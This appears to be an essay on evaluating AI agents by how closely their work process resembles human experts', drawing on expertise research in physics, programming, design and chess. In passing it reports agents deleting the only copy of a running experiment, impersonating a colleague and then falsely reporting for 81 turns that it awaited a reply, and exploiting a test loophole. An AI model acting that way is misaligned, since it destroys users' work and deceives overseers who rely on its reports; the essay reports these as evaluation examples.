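# Judging AI Agents by How Closely Their Work Resembles That of Human Experts

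## What it means to judge skill by process, and what prediction would require

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, choosing actions such as running a program or searching the web and reading the output. Developers and outside evaluators usually score agents by results, most often by the share of tasks they complete. Some evaluators also read the record of what an agent did and credit it with skill if it worked as a competent person would, even where it failed. This practice has a precedent in psychology, where researchers have long compared how experts and novices solve problems. Evaluators who judge agents this way are also predicting, often without saying so, that an agent that already works like an expert will soon succeed like one.

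In a hypothetical but typical attempt, an agent receives a complaint that an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders and is told to fix the program. Someone who looks only at the result learns that the agent submitted a change, a hidden test failed, and the score was zero. Someone who reads the steps also learns that the agent reproduced the wrong charge, traced it to a rounding function, wrote a small test for that function, changed the code, and saw the test pass. It never looked at refunds, which use the same function and were the subject of the hidden test.

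Both descriptions are true, and they correspond to two kinds of measurement. An outcome measure scores whether the agent accomplished the task. A process measure scores the steps the agent took, regardless of the result. A process marker is one observable feature of those steps that evaluators take as a sign of skill, such as writing a test before changing the code, or problem decomposition, which is dividing a problem into parts that can be solved separately and then combined. Process resemblance is broader and refers to how closely an agent's steps match those of a skilled human on the same kind of task.

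### Agents and their transcripts

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent under test as a language model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and feedback. The model writes some text, often including a reasoning trace (what it writes while working towards an answer), and usually ends with a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the output or the error message. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time or budget.

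The transcript is the full record of one such attempt, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts are as long as a novel. A transcript is easy to confuse with an outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. That statement is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

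### Three claims about process

People who praise an agent's process may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

They may mean that the process explains the result. In the tax example, the agent failed because it never checked what else used the function it changed, and nobody could learn that from its score of zero. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents install and run research software, gives a similar explanation. In failed runs, agents went through the same stages as in successful ones but spent less time inspecting the machine and more time repeating installation commands. Sometimes the explanation shows that the agent was not at fault. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a booking test as written after finding a loophole that served the customer better.

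People who judge skill by process may mean that a good process is valuable in itself. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In one run that passed its test, the agent ran short of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Anyone who uses agents has reason to object to such a run, whether or not it helps predict how later runs will go.

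Or they may mean that the process forecasts later ability, so that an agent with expert-like steps and a poor score today will score well after more training or in its next version. Even a perfect explanation of today's failure would not settle whether this is true, and neither would a forecast of the same attempt's result. *EarlyEval* (2026) makes the latter kind of forecast from the opening steps of a run, in order to make testing cheaper. Some of its inputs measure how much the agent's work overlaps with a reference solution, so they require a known answer.

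Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that outcomes are what matter and "a win is a win". They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that this requires patterns of behaviour across many runs. This is a fair reply, but it makes transcripts useful for judging capability only to the extent that those patterns predict how the agent will perform in practice, which has to be tested.

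### Why steps could improve before scores

There is an arithmetical reason to hope that an agent's process gives early information about its skill. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single error ruins the attempt. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten | Expected successes in 50 attempts | Chance of no success in 50 attempts |
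|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.4 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 17 | practically zero |

An agent whose chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 has improved a great deal, since it now errs on three steps in ten instead of five. But if a task has ten steps and every one must be right, the improved agent will succeed on average only once or twice in 50 attempts, and there is about a one in four chance that it will not succeed at all. A tester who compared 50 results from the old version with 50 from the new could easily conclude that the two were equally good. If someone can grade all 500 steps in those 50 attempts, including the steps that come after an error, the number of correct ones should rise from about 250 to about 350, and chance would typically move either figure by only ten or eleven. An improvement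 from 0.8 to 0.9 is half as large per step, but it raises the success rate by 24 percentage points.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for task length. On the same assumptions, an agent can complete a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For an even chance of success, that is between six and seven steps at p = 0.9, about 69 at 0.99 and about 690 at 0.999. Gains in step accuracy that look negligible can multiply the length of task an agent can complete.

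Real scores show a similar pattern. On the puzzles in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and then scores rose sharply. Yet the last step of one set of puzzles is simple division, which large models are unlikely to have learned suddenly. The paper proposes that errors accumulating across steps may explain the jump, rather than a sudden new ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider dispute. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from all-or-nothing scoring, because smoother measures improve steadily.

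In these examples, the correctness of steps or of predicted words improves steadily. Resemblance to an expert's process is a different quantity, because an agent can take correct steps in an order no expert would choose, or take wrong steps that look expert. The arithmetic gives reason to think that a sound measure of step quality would change early, but not that resemblance to a human expert is such a measure.

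### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the formula "only a baseline", and its assumptions do fail in practice.

An agent's steps are not independent. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this clustering may arise because hard tasks produce many errors, even if one error doesn't cause the next. Sinha and colleagues have firmer evidence that errors cause more errors. They had models keep a running sum and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were by the hundredth turn, though Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

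Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to make the calculation wrong. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on half its tasks and 50% on the other half. Its average is 70%, for which the table gives a success rate of 3%, but it will complete about 17% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

Agents also recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none, so some runs succeeded despite uncorrected errors. In the ten-step example, an agent with p = 0.7 that repairs half of its errors has an effective p of 0.85 per step, and completes 20% of tasks instead of 3%. In a similar calculation by Wang and colleagues, also with illustrative numbers, raising the chance of repair at each step from zero to 25% lifts the chance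 of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. How often agents recover depends heavily on their environment. After a first mistake, the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data still solved 72% of tasks, helped by failing tests and error messages, while agents operating a computer terminal solved 19%. We may therefore learn more about an agent's early skill from the errors it fails to correct than from all the errors it makes.

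The assumption that p stays constant through a task is in dispute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, an organisation that grades tasks by how long they take people. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data well, as if each task were a series of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task. He gave up the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task.

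*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that curves of success against task length cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, pooling them makes the risk appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, these runs gave no evidence of a falling risk for any model, and in one of the two data releases they suggested a rising risk for five leading models. The rising risk depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and it might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. In any case, the tenth root of an agent's success rate on a ten-step task is not a reliable estimate of the quality of its steps.

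### Four tests for a process marker

To forecast later ability, a marker should correlate with outcomes, change before they do, add information beyond the known score, and rarely appear without the skill. A marker can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest.

A marker tracks outcomes if, on tasks of equal difficulty, attempts that show it succeed more often than attempts that lack it. The length of an attempt does not track outcomes. In *DeployBench*, the agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro took the most steps, about 58 on average, but did worse than one built on GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5. Markers that seem plausible can also fail. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents on signals such as how orderly their progress is, and no single signal separated passing from failing runs with statistical significance, although a weighted combination did.

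A marker is a leading indicator if it changes across successive versions of an agent, or stages of its training, before the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, and the success rate then follows. Kirgis and colleagues mention a candidate from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. Some agents wrote unit tests, short programs that check a piece of code, and these agents had better intermediate results but no better final ones, because hardly any agent succeeded at all. Writing tests would be a leading indicator if the agents that did so were the ones whose later versions began to solve the problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared failed attempts by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model adapted to its mistakes more and repeated failed actions less. But the later model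 was also already more successful, and a comparison made after success rates have diverged can't show which changed first.

Incremental validity is the improvement a measure brings to a forecast beyond what the forecaster already knew. The idea comes from personnel testing, where psychologists asked that adding a new test predict job performance better than existing methods alone. For agents, this means forecasting later success twice, once from the current success rate alone and once from the success rate and the marker together, then comparing the errors on agents not used to fit either forecast. If the agents that check their work most are simply the ones that already score highest, the marker adds nothing. A predictor can also look accurate only because some tasks are harder than others. Wang and colleagues point to a data set in which a predictor of failure did well mostly by telling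 hard tasks from easy ones. It was close to guessing when it had to distinguish between runs of the same task early on. When two agents have both failed all 50 attempts, the success rate cannot separate them, so even a weak marker might help. But it would have to improve on evidence that is easier to collect, such as the agents' results on easier tasks or the number of milestones they reach.

A marker must also be rare among agents that lack the skill. Suppose one agent in ten has the skill, and nine in ten of those show the marker. If 30% of the unskilled agents also show it, an agent with the marker has only a 25% chance of being skilled. If 3% of them do, the chance is 77%. Language models learn from a great deal of text by skilled people, so they can reproduce the wording or layout of expert work without the skill that normally produces it. To check how rare a marker is among unskilled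 agents, an evaluator needs evidence of missing skill that does not depend on the marker, such as repeated failure on a slightly altered problem.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run would have scored highly on a checklist that counted asking the person who knows and keeping others informed, both of which a sensible employee does.

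## How experts in physics, software and engineering break down problems

Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) remarked in *Expert and novice performance in solving physics problems* that when we cannot explain superior problem solving, we tend to call it something like talent or intuition. They and other researchers in the psychology of expertise wanted to describe what experts do instead. Two of the field's best-known findings are that experts look past the surface of a problem and survey the whole problem before working on any part.

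### The expert-novice method

In most of these studies, researchers give experts and novices the same problem and ask them to think aloud while working on it. The researchers then divide each transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, into short segments, code each segment by the kind of step it contains, and look for steps or sequences that are more common in one group.

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Queensland thinking aloud as they looked for an error in a program that printed sales reports. Each had first practised on another program. A secretary typed up the recordings as short numbered phrases, and Vessey grouped the phrases into episodes that served a single goal, such as comparing the faulty printout with the correct one. One programmer's search had 24 episodes. She then grouped the episodes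 into larger phases and drew a diagram of each person's route to the error.

Two people can classify the same remark differently, so Song, Becker and colleagues (*Problem Decomposition and Recomposition in Engineering Design*, 2016) trained their raters until they agreed on more than 80% of segments. Differences in how much people say are harder to correct for. LaToza, Garlan and colleagues (*Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, 2007) observed that expert programmers talked almost constantly, while most novices fell silent for minutes at a time. A count of good ideas spoken aloud would favour such experts even if the novices had just as many.

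The most important choice is whom to call an expert. Researchers can define expertise by years in the job or by quality of work, and different people qualify under each definition.

### Sorting and solving physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked people to sort physics problems into groups. Novices sort by surface features such as ramps and pendulums, and experts by deep structure such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, according to Wolf's (2012) summary of the result in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates this with three problems. Novices would group the two that look alike, but experts would pair one of those with the third, which looks different, because conservation of energy solves both.

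How someone classifies a problem affects how they break it down. Suppose a block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp that is 5 metres long and slopes at 30 degrees, and two people have to find its speed at the bottom. The one who thinks of energy needs only the ramp's height, 2.5 metres, and gets a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 2.5), or 7 metres per second. The one who thinks of forces first finds the block's acceleration and then its speed, which is also 7 metres per second. Scoring only the answer would not distinguish between them.

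In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than 100 students each. They describe the ability to sort problems by physics principle as one of several "proxy predictors" of expertise. To show that this ability predicts expertise, researchers would have to follow students who started with the same marks and see whether those who sorted by principle became better at solving problems than those who didn't.

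Experts and novices also differ in the order of their steps. Larkin and colleagues found that on routine problems experts reason forward from the known quantities, while novices work backward from the quantity they need to find. On the ramp, a novice working backward writes down v² = 2as because it contains the speed v, sees that the acceleration a is unknown, calculates it as 9.8 × sin 30°, or 4.9, and returns to the first equation. An expert uses the same equations in the opposite order, calculating the acceleration from the slope first and then the speed.

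In *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) built two computer models to explain such differences, one of more competent solvers and one of less competent solvers. The models differed mainly in how they selected principles and how automatically they applied them. They accounted well for the order in which people applied principles to problems about motion and forces, so the order of steps carries information about the solver.

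Forward reasoning works for experts because they know where it will lead. The review *Expertise in Problem Solving* reports that less successful novices have gaps in their knowledge of physics, and that novices often do not know when to use what they have learned. A novice who reasoned forward without this knowledge would just calculate whatever the given numbers allowed.

In programming, beginners sometimes reason forward and experts backward. Trafton and Reiser cite studies in which people learning LISP tended to reason forward from the input data towards the goal. *Expertise in Software Design*, a review by Sonnentag, Niessen and Volmer, describes work by Rist in which experts who had no suitable plan in memory built one by working backward. Some researchers also count backward reasoning as an expert habit in language models, as the later section on the number game Countdown explains.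 We can therefore infer little about someone's expertise from the direction of their reasoning unless we also know how familiar the problem is to them.

A protocol without a plan may come from someone who has no idea what to do or from someone who no longer needs to think about it. In *Planning as a Process of Synthesis*, Atwood, Polson and colleagues (1978) argued that on a straightforward problem, an expert retrieves a finished plan from memory, a person of intermediate skill has to construct one, and a novice uses trial and error. If they are right, the person of intermediate skill will do the most visible planning. In *Planning and knowledge about strategies*, Sonnentag studied 35 software designers with an average of 6.6 years' experience and found that they did very little explicit planning, although they knew many useful strategies.

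### Breadth-first and depth-first decomposition

Textbook physics problems usually have one answer and few parts. Design problems are larger, and their parts affect one another, so the order in which a designer takes them up matters more. In breadth-first decomposition, the designer outlines all the parts before detailing any. In depth-first decomposition, the designer finishes one part before turning to the next. (Neither term refers here to how many moves ahead a person looks, as it might in chess.)

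Breadth-first work tends to reveal conflicts between parts of a design while they are still easy to fix. For example, one person designing a library's lending system might begin by listing loans, returns, reservations and fines, and notice that all four depend on knowing where a book is. Another might write the whole loans program first and discover a week later that it has no way to hold a reserved book.

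The classic study, *The Processes Involved in Designing Software* (1981) by Jeffries, Turner, Polson and Atwood, compared students with professionals. According to Sonnentag and colleagues, the experts divided the problem into major parts and then went over it several times, adding detail on each pass. The more advanced novices also worked from the top down and breadth-first, but they made fewer passes and added less detail. In that study, the number of passes therefore distinguished experts from advanced novices better than breadth-first order did. Sonnentag and colleagues call experts' breadth-first decomposition a consistent result across many studies, "albeit with very small samples".

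Song and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 50 people working in pairs. Each pair had about an hour to propose a device that would help elderly people raise and lower a window. Coders noted whether each remark about the design concerned the whole problem, the interaction between parts, or the details of one part. They counted a move towards detail as decomposition and a move back towards the whole as recomposition.

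| | First-year students | Final-year students | Professional engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Remarks about the whole problem | 11.1% | 12.6% | 20.9% |
| Remarks about interactions between parts | 17.4% | 16.8% | 23.8% |
| Remarks about details of one part | 71.5% | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Moves towards detail | 15.1% | 15.2% | 22.4% |
| Moves towards the whole | 15.3% | 15.3% | 22.6% |

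Song and colleagues conclude that the engineers tended to work breadth-first and the students depth-first. They inferred this from how the pairs divided their effort between the levels, not from the order in which the pairs took up the parts. The moves between levels don't establish it either. A designer who outlined every part before filling in the details would rarely change level, so frequent changes suggest going back and forth between the whole and the parts. In interviews, however, the engineers said they had started with the big picture, broken it into pieces and then combined the pieces. The students' accounts varied, and some pairs had thought the problem too simple to divide.

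The final-year students are the most relevant group for judging whether decomposition is an early sign of skill. They decomposed the problem no more than first-year students did, although they knew more. For example, most of them were aware of the legal standards for accessibility, which most first-year pairs ignored. If decomposition improved before other abilities, the final-year students should have decomposed more. This evidence is indirect, because Song and colleagues compared different students at one time instead of following the same students through their degrees. They call the study a pilot, and the five pairs of engineers differed widely in how much they talked about the whole problem. They also report no scores for design quality, so their results cannot show whether pairs that decomposed more produced better designs.

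### Vessey's experts and the problem of circularity

Vessey did measure results. The program in her study was supposed to print a branch or customer number once and then leave the space blank until the number changed. She removed an instruction that reset a marker in the program's memory, so the numbers repeated on line after line. Half the programmers worked on a version in which the missing instruction was harder to find.

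She first asked managers which of the 16 programmers were experts, but the managers mainly went by length of service. So she classified the programmers again, using the protocols. She reasoned that experts group the lines of a program into meaningful units, which psychologists call chunking, and that this should let them move through it smoothly. She counted how often each programmer switched activities, went back to check the original problem, or moved to a different place in the material. For each version of the error, she classed the four smoothest programmers as experts and the other four as novices.

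Vessey's labels, together with the version of the error, accounted for 73.7% of the variation in the time programmers took. The managers' labels accounted for 36.1%. The programmers Vessey labelled experts took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, and those she labelled novices took 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five programmers who made a wrong correction were among those she labelled novices. The fastest programmer, who finished in 8 minutes 40 seconds, had been in the profession for two weeks.

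Vessey defined expertise by how smoothly a programmer debugged, so her finding that experts debug smoothly is true by definition and doesn't show that a reader of protocols can judge skill better than a manager can. The link between smoothness and speed isn't true by definition, but much of it comes from the way she counted. Her two groups spent about the same time on each episode, so a programmer who needed more episodes took longer and also had more occasions to switch activity or place. Mistakes had a similar effect, because programmers who proposed a wrong correction learned that it was wrong and started searching again. Failing at the task could therefore produce the erratic behaviour that led Vessey to classify someone as a novice.

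Vessey acknowledged that nobody had tested her classification on other data. To test its incremental validity, researchers would have to check whether programmers' labels from one program, added to their times on that program, improve predictions of their times on another.

Her second analysis concerns decomposition. She called a programmer's search breadth-first if the programmer did not commit to one early explanation of the error, which is different from outlining all the parts of a design. Breadth-first search combined with an understanding of the program as a system reproduced her expert and novice labels for 15 of the 16 programmers. Breadth-first search alone was a weak sign of expertise, because all eight experts used it but so did four of the eight novices. Seeing it would raise the chance that a programmer was one of her experts from one in two to two in three.

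Some other plausible signs of expertise distinguished the experts from the novices less well. The experts' first guesses about the error were no better than the novices', though the experts were more willing to give up a wrong one. Only one programmer ever stated the right cause as a hypothesis. Five of the eight experts read the program in the order it was written, whereas the novices more often followed the order in which the computer would run it. Studies by Jeffries and by Nanja and Cook found the opposite, with advanced programmers following the order of execution.

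### Treating the cause or the symptom

LaToza and colleagues gave 13 developers two design faults to work on in jEdit, a text editor with about 54,700 lines of code, with an hour and a half for each. The three "experts" had worked in industry for 3, 10 and 10.5 years, and the ten "novices" for 0 to 3 years. One fault was that the editor updated its status bar six or seven times whenever the user switched to another file. Four novices deleted updates that seemed unnecessary, five made no change, and one added code to record the updates. All three experts dealt with the cause by adding a switch that held back the updates until the new file was in place.

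The experts' unanimity is less impressive than it sounds. The third expert had no more industry experience than two of the novices, and LaToza and colleagues put him in the expert group partly because he had made the same change as the other two on one of the tasks. On the second fault he treated the symptom, as several novices did. Without him, the comparison includes only two experts, although both dealt with the cause in both tasks.

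Whether someone has treated the cause can also be judged from the finished repair, so it is closer to an outcome measure than to a process marker. The steps experts and novices took to reach a repair were harder to tell apart. Experts examined no more of the program than novices did, though they avoided some irrelevant parts on which novices wasted time. They also described the code more abstractly. Within about a minute, one expert said, "Well this is just updating a cache", meaning that the code stored a calculated value for later use. A novice was still going through the same code statement by statement 51 minutes into the task. Using the word "cache" takes no great skill, but the remark is good evidence of understanding because the same expert went on to remove the cause of the fault.

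### When skilled designers leave the order

To plan breadth-first, a designer must be able to see the parts of the problem at the start. But clients often leave requirements vague, and a detail may show that the whole outline is wrong. Guindon, and Ball and Ormerod, found skilled designers departing from the top-down order to pursue ideas or difficulties as they arose. In experiments by Davies, summarised by Sonnentag and colleagues, experienced programmers also worked flexibly. They did not necessarily have more plans than novices, but they switched between them readily, while novices followed theirs more linearly.

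Not all experts work like this. Lang and Ormerod (1995), in *Control Strategies Used By Expert Program Designers*, studied four experts in the programming language Prolog and found that they kept mostly to a structured approach, which Lang and Ormerod named "children-first" because they thought it combined the advantages of breadth-first and depth-first design. These findings need not conflict, since an expert may keep to a plan on a familiar problem and depart from it on an unfamiliar one. But a checklist that rewarded top-down order would lead to lower scores for some very good designers.

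Markers of expertise also may not carry over from one field to another. *Expertise in Design* (Cross, 2004) reviewed studies of designers and concluded that some aspects of their expertise differ significantly from expertise in other fields.

### Years of experience or quality of work

Most of these studies compare people who have long careers with people who have short ones. Sonnentag and colleagues report that 84% of the quasi-experimental studies of software expertise published between 1981 and 1997 defined expertise by experience. This definition is reasonable when one group consists of beginners, who generally improve as they learn, but it works badly among professionals. In Sonnentag's *Excellent Software Professionals* (1995), 33 of 200 people stood out in nominations by their peers. Their experience was broader than their colleagues' but not longer, and they spent similar amounts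 of time designing, coding and testing.

Sonnentag (1998), in *Expertise in professional software design*, tested the markers more strictly by comparing professionals with each other. Forty designers worked on the same kind of task, and she used peer nominations and performance on a design to identify 12 high performers and 12 moderate ones. The high performers did more local planning (planning the next stretch of work instead of the whole) and used feedback more. The moderate performers made more remarks unrelated to the task. The two groups had equally long careers, so length of experience did not explain the differences.

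Spending more time analyzing requirements does not always indicate expertise. Experienced designers spend more time than students clarifying what a program must do, but in Sonnentag's study the moderate performers spent more time on this than the high performers. The two groups did not differ at the beginning, but the moderate performers kept returning to the requirements later, perhaps because they had not understood them the first time. Yet the high performers were more likely to recommend problem comprehension as a strategy, so a checklist built from their advice would give credit for an activity on which they themselves had spent less time.

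Breadth-first decomposition has not had a comparable test. Sonnentag and colleagues list it among the differences between experienced and inexperienced people, but they list nothing like it among the differences between high and moderate performers. They include the pursuit of abstract goals in both lists. Koubek and Salvendy found that the pursuit of abstract goals was the only thing they measured about the process that distinguished high from moderate performers among professional programmers. Pennington found that good professionals, when reading a program, alternated between the code and the real-world matters it dealt with, while weaker ones stayed with one or the other.

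The two definitions also lead to different findings about whether skill carries over to new work. Agarwal and colleagues gave an unfamiliar design method to 22 computer scientists with more than two years' experience of an older one, and to 24 business students who knew little of either. The computer scientists' designs were no better overall than the students' and were worse in some details. Collani and Schömann defined experts by performance, and their experts learned a new programming language faster and with fewer errors. Sonnentag and colleagues suggest that the computer scientists had routine expertise, which helps with well-known tasks, while Collani and Schömann's experts had adaptive expertise, which transfers to new ones. A marker taken from people with routine expertise may therefore show only that someone has done this kind of task many times.

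None of this research shows that a marker changes before results do. Almost all of it compares groups that already differ in skill. Sonnentag and colleagues point out that abstract goals might make people better programmers, or people might be able to pursue abstract goals because they are already good. They call for studies that follow people over several years. Until such studies exist, the markers in the table below describe skilled people, and it is an assumption that they predict who will become skilled.

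| Marker | What researchers observed | In whom | How they defined expertise | Where the marker reverses or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by principle | Experts grouped problems by deep structure, novices by appearance (Chi and colleagues) | Physics experts and novices | Training and experience | No reversal in these studies |
| Forward reasoning | Experts worked from the given facts, novices from the goal (Larkin and colleagues) | Physics experts and novices | Training and experience | Programming: LISP beginners reason forward, and experts without a stored plan work backward |
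| Breadth-first decomposition | Experts outlined the parts, then added detail in repeated passes (Jeffries and colleagues) | Software students and professionals | Years | Vague or unfamiliar design problems, where skilled designers may leave the order; advanced novices show the marker too |
| Frequent decomposition | Engineers moved between the whole and the details more often (Song and colleagues) | 25 pairs of students and engineers | Years | Unknown: one task, no quality scores |
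| Smooth debugging | Smooth workers were faster and made no wrong corrections (Vessey) | 16 professional programmers | Smoothness itself | Unknown: one program, and the definition is circular |
| Treating the cause | Experts changed the underlying design more often (LaToza and colleagues) | 13 developers | Years, and for one expert partly the repair he made | One of three experts treated the symptom on one of two tasks |
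| Long analysis of requirements | Experienced designers did more of it than students (Sonnentag and colleagues) | Students and professionals | Years | Design tasks among professionals: moderate performers did more than high performers |
| Local planning and use of feedback | High performers did more of both (Sonnentag) | 24 professional designers | Results and peer nomination | Possibly routine problems, where an expert may retrieve a finished plan |

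## Chess players' search and the programs that won without imitating it

Chess has an independent measure of skill, which few of the studies of designers and programmers had. The Elo system calculates a player's rating from the results of their games. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Researchers can therefore check whether a feature of players' thinking becomes more common as ratings rise. Because computers play the same game by other methods, researchers can also check whether markers of skill found in people indicate skill in machines.

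### What players said while choosing a move

Between 1938 and 1943 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who also played chess internationally, showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. The players ranged from ordinary club members to six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe (de Groot, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978; first published in Dutch in 1946).

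His main comparison used a position in which White can win by giving up a strong bishop for a knight. Five grandmasters and five "experts", club players ranking just below masters, gave these average results (a half-move is a move by one side):

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
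| Longest line considered, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| De Groot's score for the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

De Groot found that the stronger players did not look further ahead, although he had expected them to. One expert calculated ten half-moves deep, as far as any of the grandmasters. Yet all five experts missed the win, while four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won.

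De Groot concluded that the form of a protocol does not generally reveal whether a grandmaster or an expert produced it. The two groups differed in which moves they thought about. Many of the weaker players never mentioned the winning move, because it meant exchanging a bishop that seemed too valuable to give up. A reader could spot this omission in a protocol only by already knowing that the move was good. That reader would be grading the player's chess and would not need to compare the player's method with a grandmaster's.

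### What masters see in five seconds

De Groot thought that a master grasps what matters in a position almost at once. To test this, he had four players, including himself, look at positions for a few seconds each and then reconstruct them. Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, an expert 68% and a weaker club player 51%.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a middle-game position with about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to chunking, which means remembering a familiar group of pieces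 as one item, rather than simply to a better memory. Someone who can hold only about five items in mind can remember 20 pieces if each item is a group of four.

Three players are a very small sample, and later experiments generally found that strong players keep a slight advantage on random positions. But recall of real positions follows strength closely. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) cites a sample of 25 players in which ratings accounted for 72.3% of the variation in recall. The test still could not rank chess programs, because even a weak program stores every position perfectly, random or real.

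### Why later studies found deeper search

Gobet gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. The average depth of their lines was 5.0 half-moves for masters, 4.6 for experts, 3.7 for class A players and 2.9 for class B players, the weakest group. Depth rose by about 0.6 of a half-move for every 200 rating points. Only the difference between masters and class B players was statistically reliable, so de Groot, who compared ten people from the upper levels, was unlikely to find a difference. The longest line, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player could not judge the positions he reached and so did not know when to stop.

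Mean search depth explained about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. Three process measures together (time taken, mean depth and how persistently a player returned to the same move) explained 35.1%, compared with 29.2% for the rating alone. This difference does not establish that a transcript adds information to a known rating, because Gobet selected the three measures from a longer list using the same 48 players. He used them to explain the moves chosen in those same transcripts and did not test whether they predict move quality in later games.

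The choice of position also affects how deeply players search. In de Groot's position, a player with enough knowledge can see that White is winning without looking more than nine half-moves ahead, and Gobet suspects that it was too easy to make masters search deeply. People seem to plan about as far as a problem demands. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps, and their first plans best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as each puzzle required. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex chess positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* and found a strong effect of skill on search depth. Some of their figures for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies.

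But search depth does not always increase with skill. In a study by Saariluoma that Gobet describes, masters searched 5.1 moves deep on average, while two stronger players, an international master and a grandmaster, searched only 3.6. A very strong player may stop early because the outcome is already clear. Speed may be a more consistent sign of skill. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than experts.

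All these studies rely on what players say. Reuben Fine, one of de Groot's grandmasters, objected that masters make many quick calculations they have no time to report, and de Groot accepted that this was possible. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided the problem by inferring how far ahead players plan from the moves they make. They used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. Their computer model scores a position by counting features of the board, explores the most promising continuations, drops poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They fitted the model's settings to each player's moves and measured planning depth as the length of the best line in the resulting search, counting both sides' moves. The model predicted 40.8% of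 moves it had not been fitted to, well above chance, and its searches matched where players looked on the board.

Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session and their ratings by 90 points overall. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth increased by about one move per 100 games. The increase is more trustworthy than the absolute depth. The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report, and it gives lower estimates if it stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change.

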